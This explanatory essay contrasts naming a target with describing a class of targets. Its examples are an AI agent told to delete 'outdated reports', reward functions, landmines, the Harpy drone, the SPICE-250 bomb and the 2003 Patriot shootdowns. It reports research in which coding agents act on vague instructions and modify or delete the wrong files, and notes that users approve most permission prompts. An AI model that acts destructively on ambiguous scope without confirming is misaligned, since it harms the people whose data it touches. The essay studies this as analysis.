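# Specifying a goal by class or by instance: who chooses what an AI agent acts upon

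## The difference between naming a thing and describing a kind of thing

Anyone who gives a machine a job has to tell it what to act on. One way is to name a particular thing, such as one file, one radar or one company's server. Another is to describe a kind of thing and let the machine find whatever fits, but then the machine does some of the choosing. Weapons designers, machine-learning researchers and people who use AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or calling other software) all rely on descriptions, mostly because they cannot list in advance everything they want the machine to deal with. The crew of an air-defence battery, for example, does not know which missile will arrive.

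An agent with access to a shared folder could be told to "delete report-7.pdf" or to "delete the outdated reports". The first instruction leaves the agent almost nothing to decide. The second leaves open what makes a report outdated (its age, a newer version, a lapsed contract), which features of a file would show this, where to look, whether a slide deck counts as a report, and whether anybody will see a list before the files are deleted. The agent has to settle all of these questions to act, and it may do so without telling anyone.

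An instance is one particular thing, such as report-7.pdf. A class description gives the features a thing must have for the machine to act on it, without identifying the things that have them. The membership test is the procedure the machine uses to decide whether a thing fits the description. The candidates are all the things the machine can access and test.

### A sloop, a spy and a book on a table

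Philosophers studied the same difference in ordinary language long before anyone built software agents. In *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956), the American logician W. V. Quine considered the sentence "I want a sloop", a sloop being a kind of sailing boat. The speaker may want a certain boat, perhaps one moored in the harbour. Or the speaker may want "mere relief from slooplessness", as Quine put it, in which case any sloop will do. Quine called the wish for a certain boat relational and the wish for any boat notional. In logical notation they differ in where "there is an x" (written ∃x) stands:

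- Relational: ∃x (x is a sloop, and I wish that I have x)
- Notional: I wish that ∃x (x is a sloop, and I have x)

In the relational formula, the wish is about a particular boat, while in the notional formula the wish contains only a description of one. Many boats may fit that description, or none.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Transitive Verbs* gives a quick test for the notional reading: add "but no particular one". The phrase makes sense after "delete an outdated report" but not after "delete report-7.pdf". Plurals can have either reading. If the police are looking for the witnesses to an incident, they may be looking for everyone who saw it, with no idea who those people are, or for four particular men, for unrelated reasons, who happen to be all the witnesses. "The outdated reports" can likewise state a rule or be shorthand for four files that the person has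 open on the screen.

Quine saw a difficulty with the relational reading that also applies to instructions. In his example, Ralph suspects a man in a brown hat of being a spy. He has also seen a grey-haired man at the beach, a pillar of the community, whom he does not suspect. Ralph does not know that both are the same man, Bernard J. Ortcutt. Whether Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy has no simple answer, because he believes different things of him under different descriptions. Similarly, if a manager wants the "old draft" gone and "the version the client signed" kept, without knowing that they are the same document, no membership test can satisfy both wishes, however exact it is.

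Ten years later, Keith Donnellan's *Reference and Definite Descriptions* (1966) distinguished two ways speakers use a description. In the attributive use, the speaker means whatever fits the words. In the referential use, the speaker already has something in mind and uses the words to point it out. One of his examples is the order "Bring me the book on the table." If the speaker wants a particular book that is actually lying beside the table, a helper can pick it up, ask whether this is the one, and be right, even though the description was wrong. But if the speaker has just heard that someone put a book on a prize antique table where nothing should lie, only a book on that table will do, and if there is none, nobody can obey the order.

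Donnellan held that the speaker's intentions determine which use applies, rather than the grammar or the word meanings, though he admitted that he had only intuitions to support this and no argument. Philosophers have since disputed whether the difference belongs to the meaning of the sentence or only to what the speaker means by it. The dispute matters little to whoever receives the order, since on either view the words may not reveal which use the speaker intended. A manager who types "delete the outdated reports" with four files in mind means those four files. An agent that receives only the words may well take them as a rule and delete every outdated report.

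### Four sets and three gaps

Richard Moyes drew a simple picture of the problem for weapons in Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019), a paper for a British organisation that scrutinises weapons. One circle holds the things a weapon's user intends to hit, another holds the things that will set the weapon off, and the two overlap only in part. For machines in general it pays to divide the second circle, because what a description covers and what a machine's test accepts can come apart, and because no machine can reach everything in the world. That gives four sets:

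- I, the things the person intends the machine to act on
- D, the things the description covers
- T, the things the machine's test accepts
- C, the candidates within reach

When the machine works as built, it can act only on things that are in both T and C, written T ∩ C. It may wrongly act on anything in T ∩ C that is outside I, and it will miss anything in I that is outside T ∩ C. At the moment of action, the person's intention affects what the machine does only through the description and the test, or through someone who steps in to check.

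Errors enter at three places. A wording gap separates I from D when the description covers things the person did not want or leaves out things they did. People rarely state the exceptions they take for granted, and often do not think of them until one turns up. A testing gap separates D from T. Software cannot tell directly whether a file is "outdated", so the agent checks something else, such as the date of the last change. This measurable stand-in is called a proxy feature, and it will sometimes misclassify a file.

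The timing gap is the difference between the surroundings when the person gives the order and when the machine carries it out. Things arrive, leave and change, so the same words and the same test can pick out different members on Friday than they did on Monday. *Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions*, a paper on how programs can produce descriptions that people will understand, counts a description as distinguishing only if it fits the intended thing and nothing else present. Whether a description is distinguishing therefore depends on the surroundings, and "the small dog" no longer singles out one dog once a second small dog walks in.

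An example with ten files shows all three gaps. On Monday, a manager tells an agent to delete the outdated reports at the end of the week, meaning reports that a newer version has replaced. The agent's test accepts any file whose name begins with "report" and that nobody has changed for a year. The agent runs this test on Friday night.

| File | What it is | Intended (I) | Described (D) | Test accepts (T) | In reach on Friday (C) | Result |
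|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| report-1.pdf | Replaced, old | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Deleted, rightly |
| report-2.pdf | Replaced, old | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Deleted, rightly |
| report-3.pdf | Replaced, old, but the auditor needs it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Deleted, wrongly |
| report-4.pdf | Replaced, but a colleague re-saved it last week | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Missed |
| report-5.pdf | Old but still in force | No | No | Yes | Yes | Deleted, wrongly |
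| report-6.pdf | In force, changed last month | No | No | No | Yes | Kept, rightly |
| report-7.pdf | Replaced, old | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Deleted, rightly |
| minutes-8.pdf | Old minutes the manager loosely counts as a report | Yes | No | No | Yes | Missed |
| report-9.pdf | Replaced, old, on a colleague's laptop | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Missed |
| report-10.pdf | Replaced, old; another team moved it in on Wednesday and still uses it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Deleted, wrongly |

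The manager loses report-3 because of the wording gap, which also leaves minutes-8 in place. The testing gap explains the errors with report-4 and report-5. Report-10 is lost because of timing. If the agent had run on Monday, report-10 would have been safe in another folder, and the agent would have deleted five files, two of them wrongly. The agent cannot reach report-9.

The manager meant the agent to delete six files, and it deleted six. A message saying "six files deleted" would look right, even though three of those files were deleted by mistake and three of the intended files are still there. A count is a poor way to check whether the agent picked the right members of a class, because wrong inclusions and omissions can cancel out.

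### Why a name is only a matter of degree

Names have these problems too, because something still has to match a name to the world, and the match can fail or go out of date. If a colleague saves this year's figures as report-7.pdf on Thursday, carrying out the instruction "delete report-7.pdf" on Friday destroys them, even though the instruction is exact. Coordinates have the same weakness. Moyes notes that faulty intelligence can lead a commander to strike the wrong location, and a vehicle can drive away from the right one.

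A name can also match something other than the intended target. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents that mishandled files. In one, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home directory instead, because a bare tilde on the command line is shorthand for that directory.

Many cases fall between a single name and an open class. A closed list of five files cannot grow, so it could never come to include report-10, but each of the five entries can go out of date separately. If someone made the list by applying a rule, the list also keeps any errors the rule had that day. Some descriptions are almost as narrow as names. Moyes gives the example of a weapon that recognises the acoustic signatures of individual enemy ships, which few other objects would match.

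In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how agents' behavior changes as an instruction moves along this scale. They gave agents 69 kinds of software maintenance task, such as deleting a stale branch of code or rolling back a release. For each task they kept the environment fixed and varied the wording, in part by moving in four steps from a full, unique name for the object to a phrase like "the old one" that matched several candidates. When agents acted on a unique name, they did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of runs and touched a wrong object in 9.6%. When they acted on the vaguest references, those figures were 8.6% and 75.1%. Yet agents acted only a little less often when the reference was vague, in about 60% of runs with the vaguest reference compared with about 71% with a unique name.

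These rates do not carry over to the strongest models of late 2026, since the models tested were mostly small and the researchers had switched off confirmation. The direction of the effect is hard to dismiss, though, because only the wording changed. The 9.6% also matters because agents touched wrong objects even when they had an exact name. Part of that may come from another variable in the experiment, since some of those instructions named the object exactly but were vague about what to do with it.

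### Target profiles, reward functions and task briefs

A target profile is the set of conditions, mostly patterns of sensor data, under which a weapon will apply force. Article 36 contrasts weapons that apply force to a "where and when", such as an artillery shell whose crew has chosen the spot, with weapons that apply force to a "what". With the second kind, nobody sets the time and place of the strike; the weapon strikes when its sensors register a match. A pressure mine's profile is a weight, and that of the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, is a radar signal. The profile both describes the target and tests for it, so it can include only what the sensor can detect. A pressure plate detects weight, so the mine has to use weight as a proxy for being a soldier.

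A reward function is a rule that gives a numerical score to what a learning system does, and training searches for behaviour that scores well. The class it describes therefore consists of behaviours rather than objects. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, treated a task as, among other things, a set of acceptable behaviours. They proved that some such sets cannot be expressed by any Markov reward function, meaning one that depends only on the present situation and not on the history. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a small example, the task "always go in the same direction". Suppose a reward function makes "always left" and "always right" equally and maximally good. Then in every position both a left step and a right step must count as best, so an agent that zigzags also scores the maximum. A Markov reward function that accepts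 both intended behaviours must also accept ones the designer doesn't want, however carefully it is written. More often, the problem is the choice of what to reward, as with the boat-racing agent that never finished its race.

A task brief is an instruction in ordinary language that tells an agent what to do, such as "Delete the outdated reports". Testers also gave briefs to the Claude models that attacked real companies during security tests in 2026. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when its words and the available context do not determine a single intended sequence of actions. Whether a brief is clear therefore depends partly on its context. The manager's instruction would probably be clear enough in a folder with a subfolder called "outdated reports".

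The effect of an incomplete brief also depends on which part is missing. In *AM-Bench* (2026), agents worked from briefs that left the goal, the context or the constraints vague or unstated. When the goal was unclear or absent, completion fell 57.2 percentage points below its level with a full brief, in part because some agents paused to ask for what they needed. When the constraints were unclear or absent, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with those constraints fell by 73.0. Where the brief left a constraint out altogether, the agents were not disobeying, since they could hardly respect a limit that nobody mentioned. But the person who wrote the brief gets back a finished job with little sign that the brief was incomplete.

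### Four questions to ask of any delegation

It is tempting to ask of each case who selected the thing that the machine acted on. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, shows why that question is too coarse. To select is to choose among candidates by some criteria. If an operator tells a weapon to find enemy vehicles of a certain type, and the weapon then finds one, "selection" might mean the operator's choice of category together with the machine's discovery of a vehicle, or the discovery alone. People who agree on every fact about the weapon can still disagree about who selected the target. Four narrower questions avoid the ambiguity:

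1. Who writes the description?
2. Who tests whether a thing fits it?
3. Who picks among the things that fit?
4. Who confirms the pick before the machine acts?

When a manager tells an agent to "delete report-7.pdf", the manager has described and picked the file, and the agent only has to match a name. When the manager says "delete the outdated reports", the manager supplies the description, but the agent decides how to test whether a report is outdated, runs the test, and deletes the matches without anyone confirming them. Nobody has to pick among the matches, because the instruction covers all of them. If the manager had instead asked the agent to delete enough old reports to free ten gigabytes, the agent would also have picked which ones to delete.

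If the agent had shown the manager its list of six files on Friday, the open class would have become a closed list, and the manager could have struck out report-3, report-5 and report-10. But the list would not have shown that report-4, minutes-8 and report-9 were missing, so confirmation protects better against wrong actions than against omissions. It also depends on somebody reading the list. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of the permission prompts they see. Some of those approvals are surely considered, but one would also expect a rate that high if users had stopped reading the prompts.

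## Landmines, the Harpy and learned target recognition: how a target profile chooses

Armies gave machines descriptions of a class of target long before anyone wrote software to do this. In the terms of Richard Moyes's paper for Article 36, landmines and automatic missile-defence guns both strike a "what" rather than a "where and when". Some guided missiles fall in between, because they steer themselves towards a radar signal that a person has picked out.

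Every weapon that strikes a "what" works in the same three stages. A sensor produces data about the surroundings, an analysis checks the data against the target profile, and if they match, the weapon applies force. The analysis can be as simple as the compression of a spring. It matters to Moyes that nobody looks at the sensor data between the first stage and the last. The process runs inside what he calls an envelope of space and time, such as a minefield for as long as its mines stay live, or a stretch of country for the hours a drone can circle above it. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) point out in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that, as a result, whoever activates such a weapon does not know at that moment which particular thing it will hit, or when, or where.

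### Why armies want weapons that find their own targets

Commanders often know what they want to destroy without knowing where it is, especially when it is a mobile radar or rocket launcher. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) advertises that crews can launch its Harpy drone without prior intelligence on the target's location.

In other cases people can see the threat but have no time to deal with it by hand. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by a peace research institute in Stockholm, counted 154 military systems with some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 49 could engage a target without a person's direct involvement. Most of the 49 protected ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles, and their crews used the autonomous mode only when a person would have been too slow to respond. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by an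 American policy group, names the Phalanx naval gun and the Patriot missile battery among such weapons that have been in service for decades.

Moyes wants strict rules for these weapons but grants that a target profile can allow a more precise or less forceful strike. A shell aimed at a launcher's last known position will land there even if the launcher has driven off and a bus has parked in its place. A weapon that searches for a launcher strikes only if its sensor detects something like one. How much this protects the bus depends on which other objects match the profile.

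### What ten kilograms lets in

International law defines an anti-personnel mine as one designed to explode at the presence, proximity or contact of a person. But a common design responds only to weight, exploding when more than about 10 kg presses on a spring-loaded plate. That target profile fits an enemy soldier, but it also fits soldiers from the side that laid the mine, a farmer, most children over two, a goat and any vehicle.

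An anti-vehicle mine uses the same mechanism with a higher threshold, typically around 150 kg, so anything that fits its profile also fits the 10 kg one. The higher threshold excludes people who are standing or walking. But the plate measures force, which is only a proxy for weight, and weight is only a proxy for being a vehicle. Moyes cites 2001 research by Loughborough University for the campaign group Landmine Action, which found that a skipping child, or someone jumping off the back of a van, can quite easily exceed 150 kg of downward force. A higher threshold also doesn't distinguish a tank from a school bus.

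The designers of a mine define its target profile when they choose the spring. The spring tests whether whatever presses on it fits that profile, and nobody confirms the result. The mine explodes under the first thing that fits, without any selection among possible targets.

### The Harpy, step by step

The Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to attack and then destroys itself in the attack. It weighs 135 kg, leaves from a canister on a truck or ship, and hunts air-defence radars by the radio signals they send out. Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System* and Sari describe much the same sequence:

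1. Before launch, the crew programs a route and a patrol area. The drone carries a stored library of the signals that known hostile radars emit.
2. After launch, it flies itself to the area and can stay there for several hours, searching along and across its track for radar emissions.
3. When it picks up a signal, it compares the signal with the library and ranks the threat.
4. If the signal matches, the drone goes into a near-vertical dive, homing on the signal, and its warhead explodes just above the radar.
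5. If the radar stops emitting before impact, the drone breaks off and can go back to circling.
6. If it finds no radar at all, it destroys itself over a designated place.

IAI's brochure, *HARPY* (2025), calls the drone a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system". People compile the library of radar signals and draw the patrol area. The drone checks each signal it detects against the library, picks one if several match, and attacks without anyone confirming the choice. Nobody on the launching side needs to know beforehand that the radar exists.

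Some writers treat the Harpy as a kind of flying mine. Sari objects that a mine only reacts to whatever touches it, while the Harpy searches for targets. A mine can therefore test only the candidates that come to one small patch of ground, whereas a Harpy can spend hours testing every radar that switches on across its patrol area.

The Harpy's target profile is much narrower than a mine's because few objects broadcast like an air-defence radar. Sari argues that the Harpy recognises its target by the hostile emission that defines the category, so selecting a particular radar requires little further judgement. That is largely right about the radar, but less so about the word "hostile". A signal can show what type of radar is transmitting, but the people who compiled the library inferred that it belongs to the enemy from who usually operates that type. If a neutral neighbour operates it too,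 the same entry will match both. The signal also doesn't show what is next to the antenna. SIPRI found in 2017 that existing target-recognition systems could not detect whether civilians were near a target, and the Harpy's warhead explodes above the antenna partly to damage the facilities around it.

A radar crew can escape the profile by switching off the radar. The attacker can tolerate this miss, since a silent radar is not guiding missiles and the drone may still be overhead when the radar comes back on. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) advertises a smaller relative of the Harpy that adds a daylight and infrared camera so that it can also strike targets that emit nothing, including "stationary and moving targets of all types". The camera allows the drone to find a silent radar by its appearance, but anything that looks enough like a radar then also fits the profile.

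IAI's larger Harop also carries a camera, but according to FlightGlobal's *IAI's Harop ups the stakes on SEAD*, it sends the picture over a satellite link to an operator, who selects the target while the drone circles. The study *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* gives this sort of human role as the reason many loitering munitions do not fit neatly under the label "autonomous weapon", which people often apply to the Harpy.

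### Recognising a target by its looks

Recognition software for weapons dates from the 1970s. For most of its history, engineers programmed it with a template for each target type, and it checked sensor data for a match. The criteria were simple. SIPRI reports that the software often recognised tanks by their shape and height, and submarines by their sound. Robotic sentry guns could only detect that a target was human, and a later section discusses the problems with that kind of profile. As of 2017, SIPRI found machine learning used for target recognition only in experimental research.

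In June 2019 the Israeli company Rafael announced that it had developed and tested learned target recognition for the SPICE-250, a small guided bomb. An aircraft can release the bomb up to 75 km from the target, according to AIN's *Spice 250 Gets AI Update* (2019). Gideon Weiss, a Rafael vice-president, called it "the first AI weapon" in FlightGlobal's *Rafael’s latest Spice missile identifies its target using artificial intelligence*. The same article reported that the weapon was not yet operational a year after the tests.

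The bomb has two ways of finding its target. Against a fixed target, it compares the live camera image with reference data stored for that mission, which Janes describes as a way round GPS jamming and errors in the target's location. The stored data depict one place, so the method picks out an individual target, much as a name does. Learned recognition works on types of target and suits moving ones. EDR Magazine's *Rafael unveils new artificial intelligence and deep learning technologies in SPICE 250* gives the company's account of the steps. The algorithm learns the characteristics of a target type before the mission. In flight, the pilot selects the type and allocates a target to each bomb. The bomb navigates towards the area by inertial guidance, switches to recognition as it gets close, and homes in on its target, with or without a person supervising.

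On this account the pilot may well have one particular vehicle in mind, but the recognition algorithm tests for a type. If the allocated vehicle has left and another of the same type has pulled in, the algorithm will accept the second vehicle. The same problem arises in Donnellan's example of the book on the table, where the speaker means one thing and the words would fit another. Lawyers use "individuation" for confirming that the thing about to be hit is the one that somebody assessed, which takes more than recognising its type. Sari notes that Rafael left it to each user's policy whether a bomb that cannot find its assigned target may attack a different one, and that the company said automatic selection of a second target might be added later. Whether the bomb attacks an instance or a class therefore depends partly on a setting that the user can change. A longer-range version keeps the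 learned recognition and, according to Autonomy Global's *AI-Enhanced SPICE 250 ER Extends Rafael’s Precision Strike Reach*, lets operators define the target type, location and strike parameters for each weapon.

The learned features are also less directly related to what makes something a target than the Harpy's signal is. A rocket launcher is a target because it fires rockets for the enemy, but a camera can record only its outline, proportions and surface. The algorithm treats some combination of these as "launcher", so it may mistake a lorry carrying long pipes for a launcher or miss a real one under a tarpaulin. In a 2019 report that SDQuebec reposted, Weiss said that the algorithm is indifferent to the data that engineers feed it, and that recognition becomes more robust the better those data represent the target. The same report describes the bomb separating a convoy of interest from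 other vehicles it has "learned" to ignore. It is safest to assume that this works well only for vehicles resembling those in the data.

Anyone can work out what fits a mine's target profile by thinking about what weighs more than 10 kg. Moyes points out that this may be impossible with a learned profile, because people cannot readily see which features trigger a match, and the things it wrongly accepts may look nothing like the target. The only way to find out is then to test the weapon, including on objects it should not attack. Moyes gives the example of a weapon that seeks the heat of vehicle engines in general. If its makers test it only on armoured vehicles, they might tell a commander that it attacks armoured vehicles, which would be true but badly misleading. Weiss's remarks concern the chance of recognising the right target, but a commander also needs to know how often the weapon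 accepts something else.

### The same profile in two places

Knowing both rates is still not enough to predict how often the weapon will be wrong. An invented calculation shows why, using Sari's example of a lorry that a sensor might mistake for a mobile rocket launcher. In this calculation, a profile accepts 95% of the launchers it tests and 1% of the lorries. Two districts each hide 20 launchers, but one has 2,000 lorries and the other has 200. The weapon tests every vehicle once.

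| District | Launchers | Lorries | Launchers accepted | Lorries accepted | Launchers as share of all matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 20 | 2,000 | 19 | 20 | 49% |
| Quiet | 20 | 200 | 19 | 2 | 90% |

In the busy district, more than half of the things that fit the profile are lorries. In the quiet one, about one in ten is. Nobody has altered the sensor, the software or the profile. With L launchers and N lorries, the share of matches that are launchers is

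0.95L / (0.95L + 0.01N)

so what counts is how many lorries there are for each launcher. At 95 lorries to one launcher, a match is as likely to be a lorry as a launcher. A maker could truthfully advertise a 1% error rate to the commanders of both districts, and one of them would be badly misled.

Moyes makes the same point about a weapon that strikes once, whose chance of hitting a military vehicle may depend directly on how many civilian vehicles are in the area. He also cites a legal commentary on real munitions, such as BONUS, that search for armoured vehicles by heat and shape. According to the commentary, an attack with these munitions is more likely to be lawful in a desert full of military vehicles than in a populated area where civilian vehicles are mixed in.

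If anything, the invented figures understate the errors in the busy district, because they hold the 1% fixed. SIPRI reports that older recognition software worked reliably in good weather against an uncluttered background, and that false detections rose significantly when either condition failed. Places with more lorries tend to have more clutter too. The errors would also be concentrated on certain models of lorry. If the algorithm mistakes one model of flatbed for a launcher, it will probably do so repeatedly, and a district where a local firm runs fifty of them would have many more false detections than the average suggests.

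### Narrow profiles and broad ones

Designers can usually make a profile stricter or looser, but they pay for it either way. A strict profile misses real targets whose sensor data do not line up closely enough, perhaps because of mud, netting or an odd viewing angle. A loose profile catches those and takes in more of everything else. To continue the invented example, here are two more settings for the same weapon in the same districts:

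| Setting | Launchers accepted | Lorries accepted | Matches in busy district | Matches in quiet district |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80% | 0.1% | 16 launchers, 2 lorries | 16 launchers, 0.2 lorries on average |
| Original | 95% | 1% | 19 launchers, 20 lorries | 19 launchers, 2 lorries |
| Loose | 100% | 5% | 20 launchers, 100 lorries | 20 launchers, 10 lorries |

Moving from the original setting to the strict one makes the weapon miss three more launchers in each district. It spares 18 lorries in the busy district and about two in the quiet one. The best setting therefore depends on the district, even for a commander who has decided exactly how many missed launchers a lorry is worth, and whoever fixes the threshold at the factory has to guess where the weapon will fly.

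Better sensors and data can improve both rates at once. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, the defence scholar Michael Horowitz imagines an algorithm trained on a very good dataset of something specific, such as Russian tanks or Chinese fighters. But a profile that specific has fewer uses, and it would help little against an enemy using captured or improvised vehicles.

Another proposal is to add exceptions, so that the weapon attacks anything that fits the profile unless it also detects, for example, an ambulance. Moyes is sceptical. Many kinds of vehicle serve as ambulances, with markings that a sensor may not detect, so testing would leave gaps for the exception too. The exception also reverses a legal presumption. Attackers must presume that things are civilian unless they have evidence otherwise, but here civilians would have to show the right sign to be safe.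 Commanders who trust the exception might then use the weapon more often, and in places they know less about. Moyes is less concerned about a ship's missile-defence gun that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire, because few kinds of object appear in that setting and they are easy to tell apart. He would still want the crew to watch the gun as closely as before.

### Shrinking the candidates

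A commander who cannot change the target profile can still affect which objects the weapon tests against it. Boulanin and colleagues recommend limits on where and how long a weapon operates, and measures to keep civilians away and let users supervise and intervene.

A smaller area contains fewer candidates, but size alone does not make each match more reliable. Half of the busy district, with 10 launchers and 1,000 lorries, would give matches for about 10 launchers and 10 lorries, which halves the number of errors but leaves the proportion of false matches unchanged. That proportion improves only if the commander picks an area where launchers are common and lorries rare, so someone has to make up for the profile's weakness by knowing roughly where the launchers are.

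Time matters because candidates keep arriving. If 100 new lorries an hour drive through the quiet district while the launchers stay put, the weapon will have tested 2,000 lorries after 18 hours, as many as in the busy district. The commander's knowledge of the area also goes out of date over those hours. A Harpy stops testing when it self-destructs, but a mine with no self-destruct mechanism goes on testing whoever steps on it after the war is over.

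A cap on the number of strikes limits how many candidates the weapon can hit without changing which objects are candidates. If ten single-use weapons each strike a different match at random, they will hit about five lorries in the busy district and about one in the quiet one. A single weapon has the same odds on its one strike, but it can make at most one wrong strike before a person has a chance to look at the result.

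Soldiers can also keep the wrong candidates out of the area. International rules allow certain landmines only inside a marked perimeter, with fences and guards to exclude civilians. Moyes notes that this has failed when fences decayed or guards had to flee, and that it can shift responsibility for staying away onto civilians.

Tight enough limits of this kind make a class description work almost like a name. A working paper from the Project on Ethical Autonomy (2015) describes one of the first guided weapons, the German Zaunkönig torpedo of the Second World War, which homed on the noise of a ship's propeller. Its profile would have accepted any ship loud enough, but a submarine crew first found an enemy ship and fired at it, and the torpedo ran straight for 400 metres before it began to listen. Many modern missiles that find their target only after launch work on the same principle. Their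 users limit the sensor's field of view and search time so that only the chosen target should be in view when the sensor switches on. The profile still describes a class, so a second ship within earshot when the torpedo starts listening can also match it.

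## The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003

An air-defence crew can do little to reduce the number of candidates, because it has to test whatever flies within range of its radar. When the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, most of what was in the air belonged to them. The US Army had sent the Patriot, a system of radars, computers and missile launchers, to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. Within two weeks Patriot crews had also shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen, each time after the computer had reported an incoming missile.

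### One minute over Kuwait

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first case. The events ran as follows:

1. In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Tornado bomber was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery that was watching for ballistic missiles began to track it.
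2. The pilot started his descent. The aircraft's flight profile now met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals much as the Harpy does.
3. The crew saw the symbol for such a missile on their display, coming directly towards them.
4. The battery sent an electronic query, to which a friendly aircraft should reply automatically, and received no answer.
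5. The crew had about a minute to decide. They launched in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and the missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet, killing both men on board.

The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The Tornado seems to have fitted the description for only part of its descent.

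### A missile class drawn for the whole world

The Patriot computer recognises hostile missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of a friendly reply. Its programmers had based the criteria for anti-radiation missiles on the many types available worldwide. The inquiry called these criteria "very broad" and said they should have been "much tauter" to fit the known threat from Iraq.

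The Ministry did not publish the criteria or say which anti-radiation missiles, if any, Iraq possessed. But according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004), Iraq fired none at coalition ground systems during the war. If so, the class had no real members in the sky, and the computer was wrong every time it labelled a track as an anti-radiation missile. This corresponds to a district with no launchers in the invented calculation about rocket launchers and lorries.

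Nobody could have been certain of this beforehand, and a crew that ignored a real anti-radiation missile might have died. Criteria fitted to Iraq would still have offered some protection. It is harder to say whether they would have excluded the Tornado, because the Ministry published no estimate of whether a descending Tornado would have matched a narrower profile.

### Silence as evidence

The query in step 4 is part of Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), which has several modes. Mode 4 is encrypted, while Mode 1 uses an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft in Iraq carried. The battery could send Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes, possibly because it had poor contact with headquarters.

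The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault unknown to its crew, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Ground staff had tested Mode 4 before take-off and found it working, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the launch. The inquiry also counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributing factor, though it is unclear how much they would have helped if the equipment had no power.

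An aircraft has to send a friendly reply to be safe, just as an ambulance has to show the right sign under the exception that Moyes distrusts. When the Tornado's equipment failed, the computer treated the lack of a reply as a feature of an enemy missile.

The American and British authorities announced their findings on the same day in May 2004 but emphasised different causes. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the IFF failure and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The notice does not mention broad classification criteria. The defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told the British parliament that "wide classification criteria" contributed to the shootdown, along with the IFF failure and rules of engagement too weak to protect an aircraft without working IFF.

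### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance throughout the war and judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and at least eight of those engagements succeeded.

But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged. About 60 Patriot units were watching them, so there may have been millions of occasions on which a unit could misread a friendly aircraft. The two shootdowns amount to about one in 20,000 missions. They were also two of the eleven engagements, or 18%, and only this rate helps a commander judge how far to trust a missile symbol.

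The Board found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation, designed for heavy missile attacks, suited these conditions poorly. Hawley, a US Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for decades, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that one of the contractor's engineers told him they had adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, a 1970s anti-missile system. Safeguard was meant to stop a nuclear attack at the edge of space, where mistaken identity was less likely and commanders would accept great risks. The Patriot operates lower down, among ordinary air traffic. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews began using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and Hawley believes the apparent success made the Army complacent.

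The Board's published summary does not discuss how broadly the programmers had defined the missile class, and its full report is classified. The British inquiry gave no figures for friendly traffic. The two explanations are compatible, much as the loose setting and the busy district were in the lorry example.

### The F/A-18 and the missile that may not have existed

On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq, killing its pilot, Nathan White. This time the aircraft was labelled a "ballistic missile", a class of weapon that Iraq was firing.

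According to Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for the same missile. Each report increased confidence in the others. Such agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because batteries with similar radars and software can make the same error. Central Command did not explain why they misidentified the jet.

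Hawley gives a different account of what the computer had labelled. He attributes the missile track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The interceptor had its own seeker, which switched on as it approached the expected target, searched for a missile and found White's jet. If Hawley is right, the problem went beyond a bad membership test to a complete failure of individuation, because the crew had assessed a missile that did not exist and the interceptor then selected a real aircraft.

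He also writes that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders had ordered units to keep their launchers on standby to allow a second look before anything fired, but had left the system in automatic mode. When the missile track appeared, the officer directing the battalion ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. In automatic mode the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready, which the officer either did not know or had forgotten under pressure.

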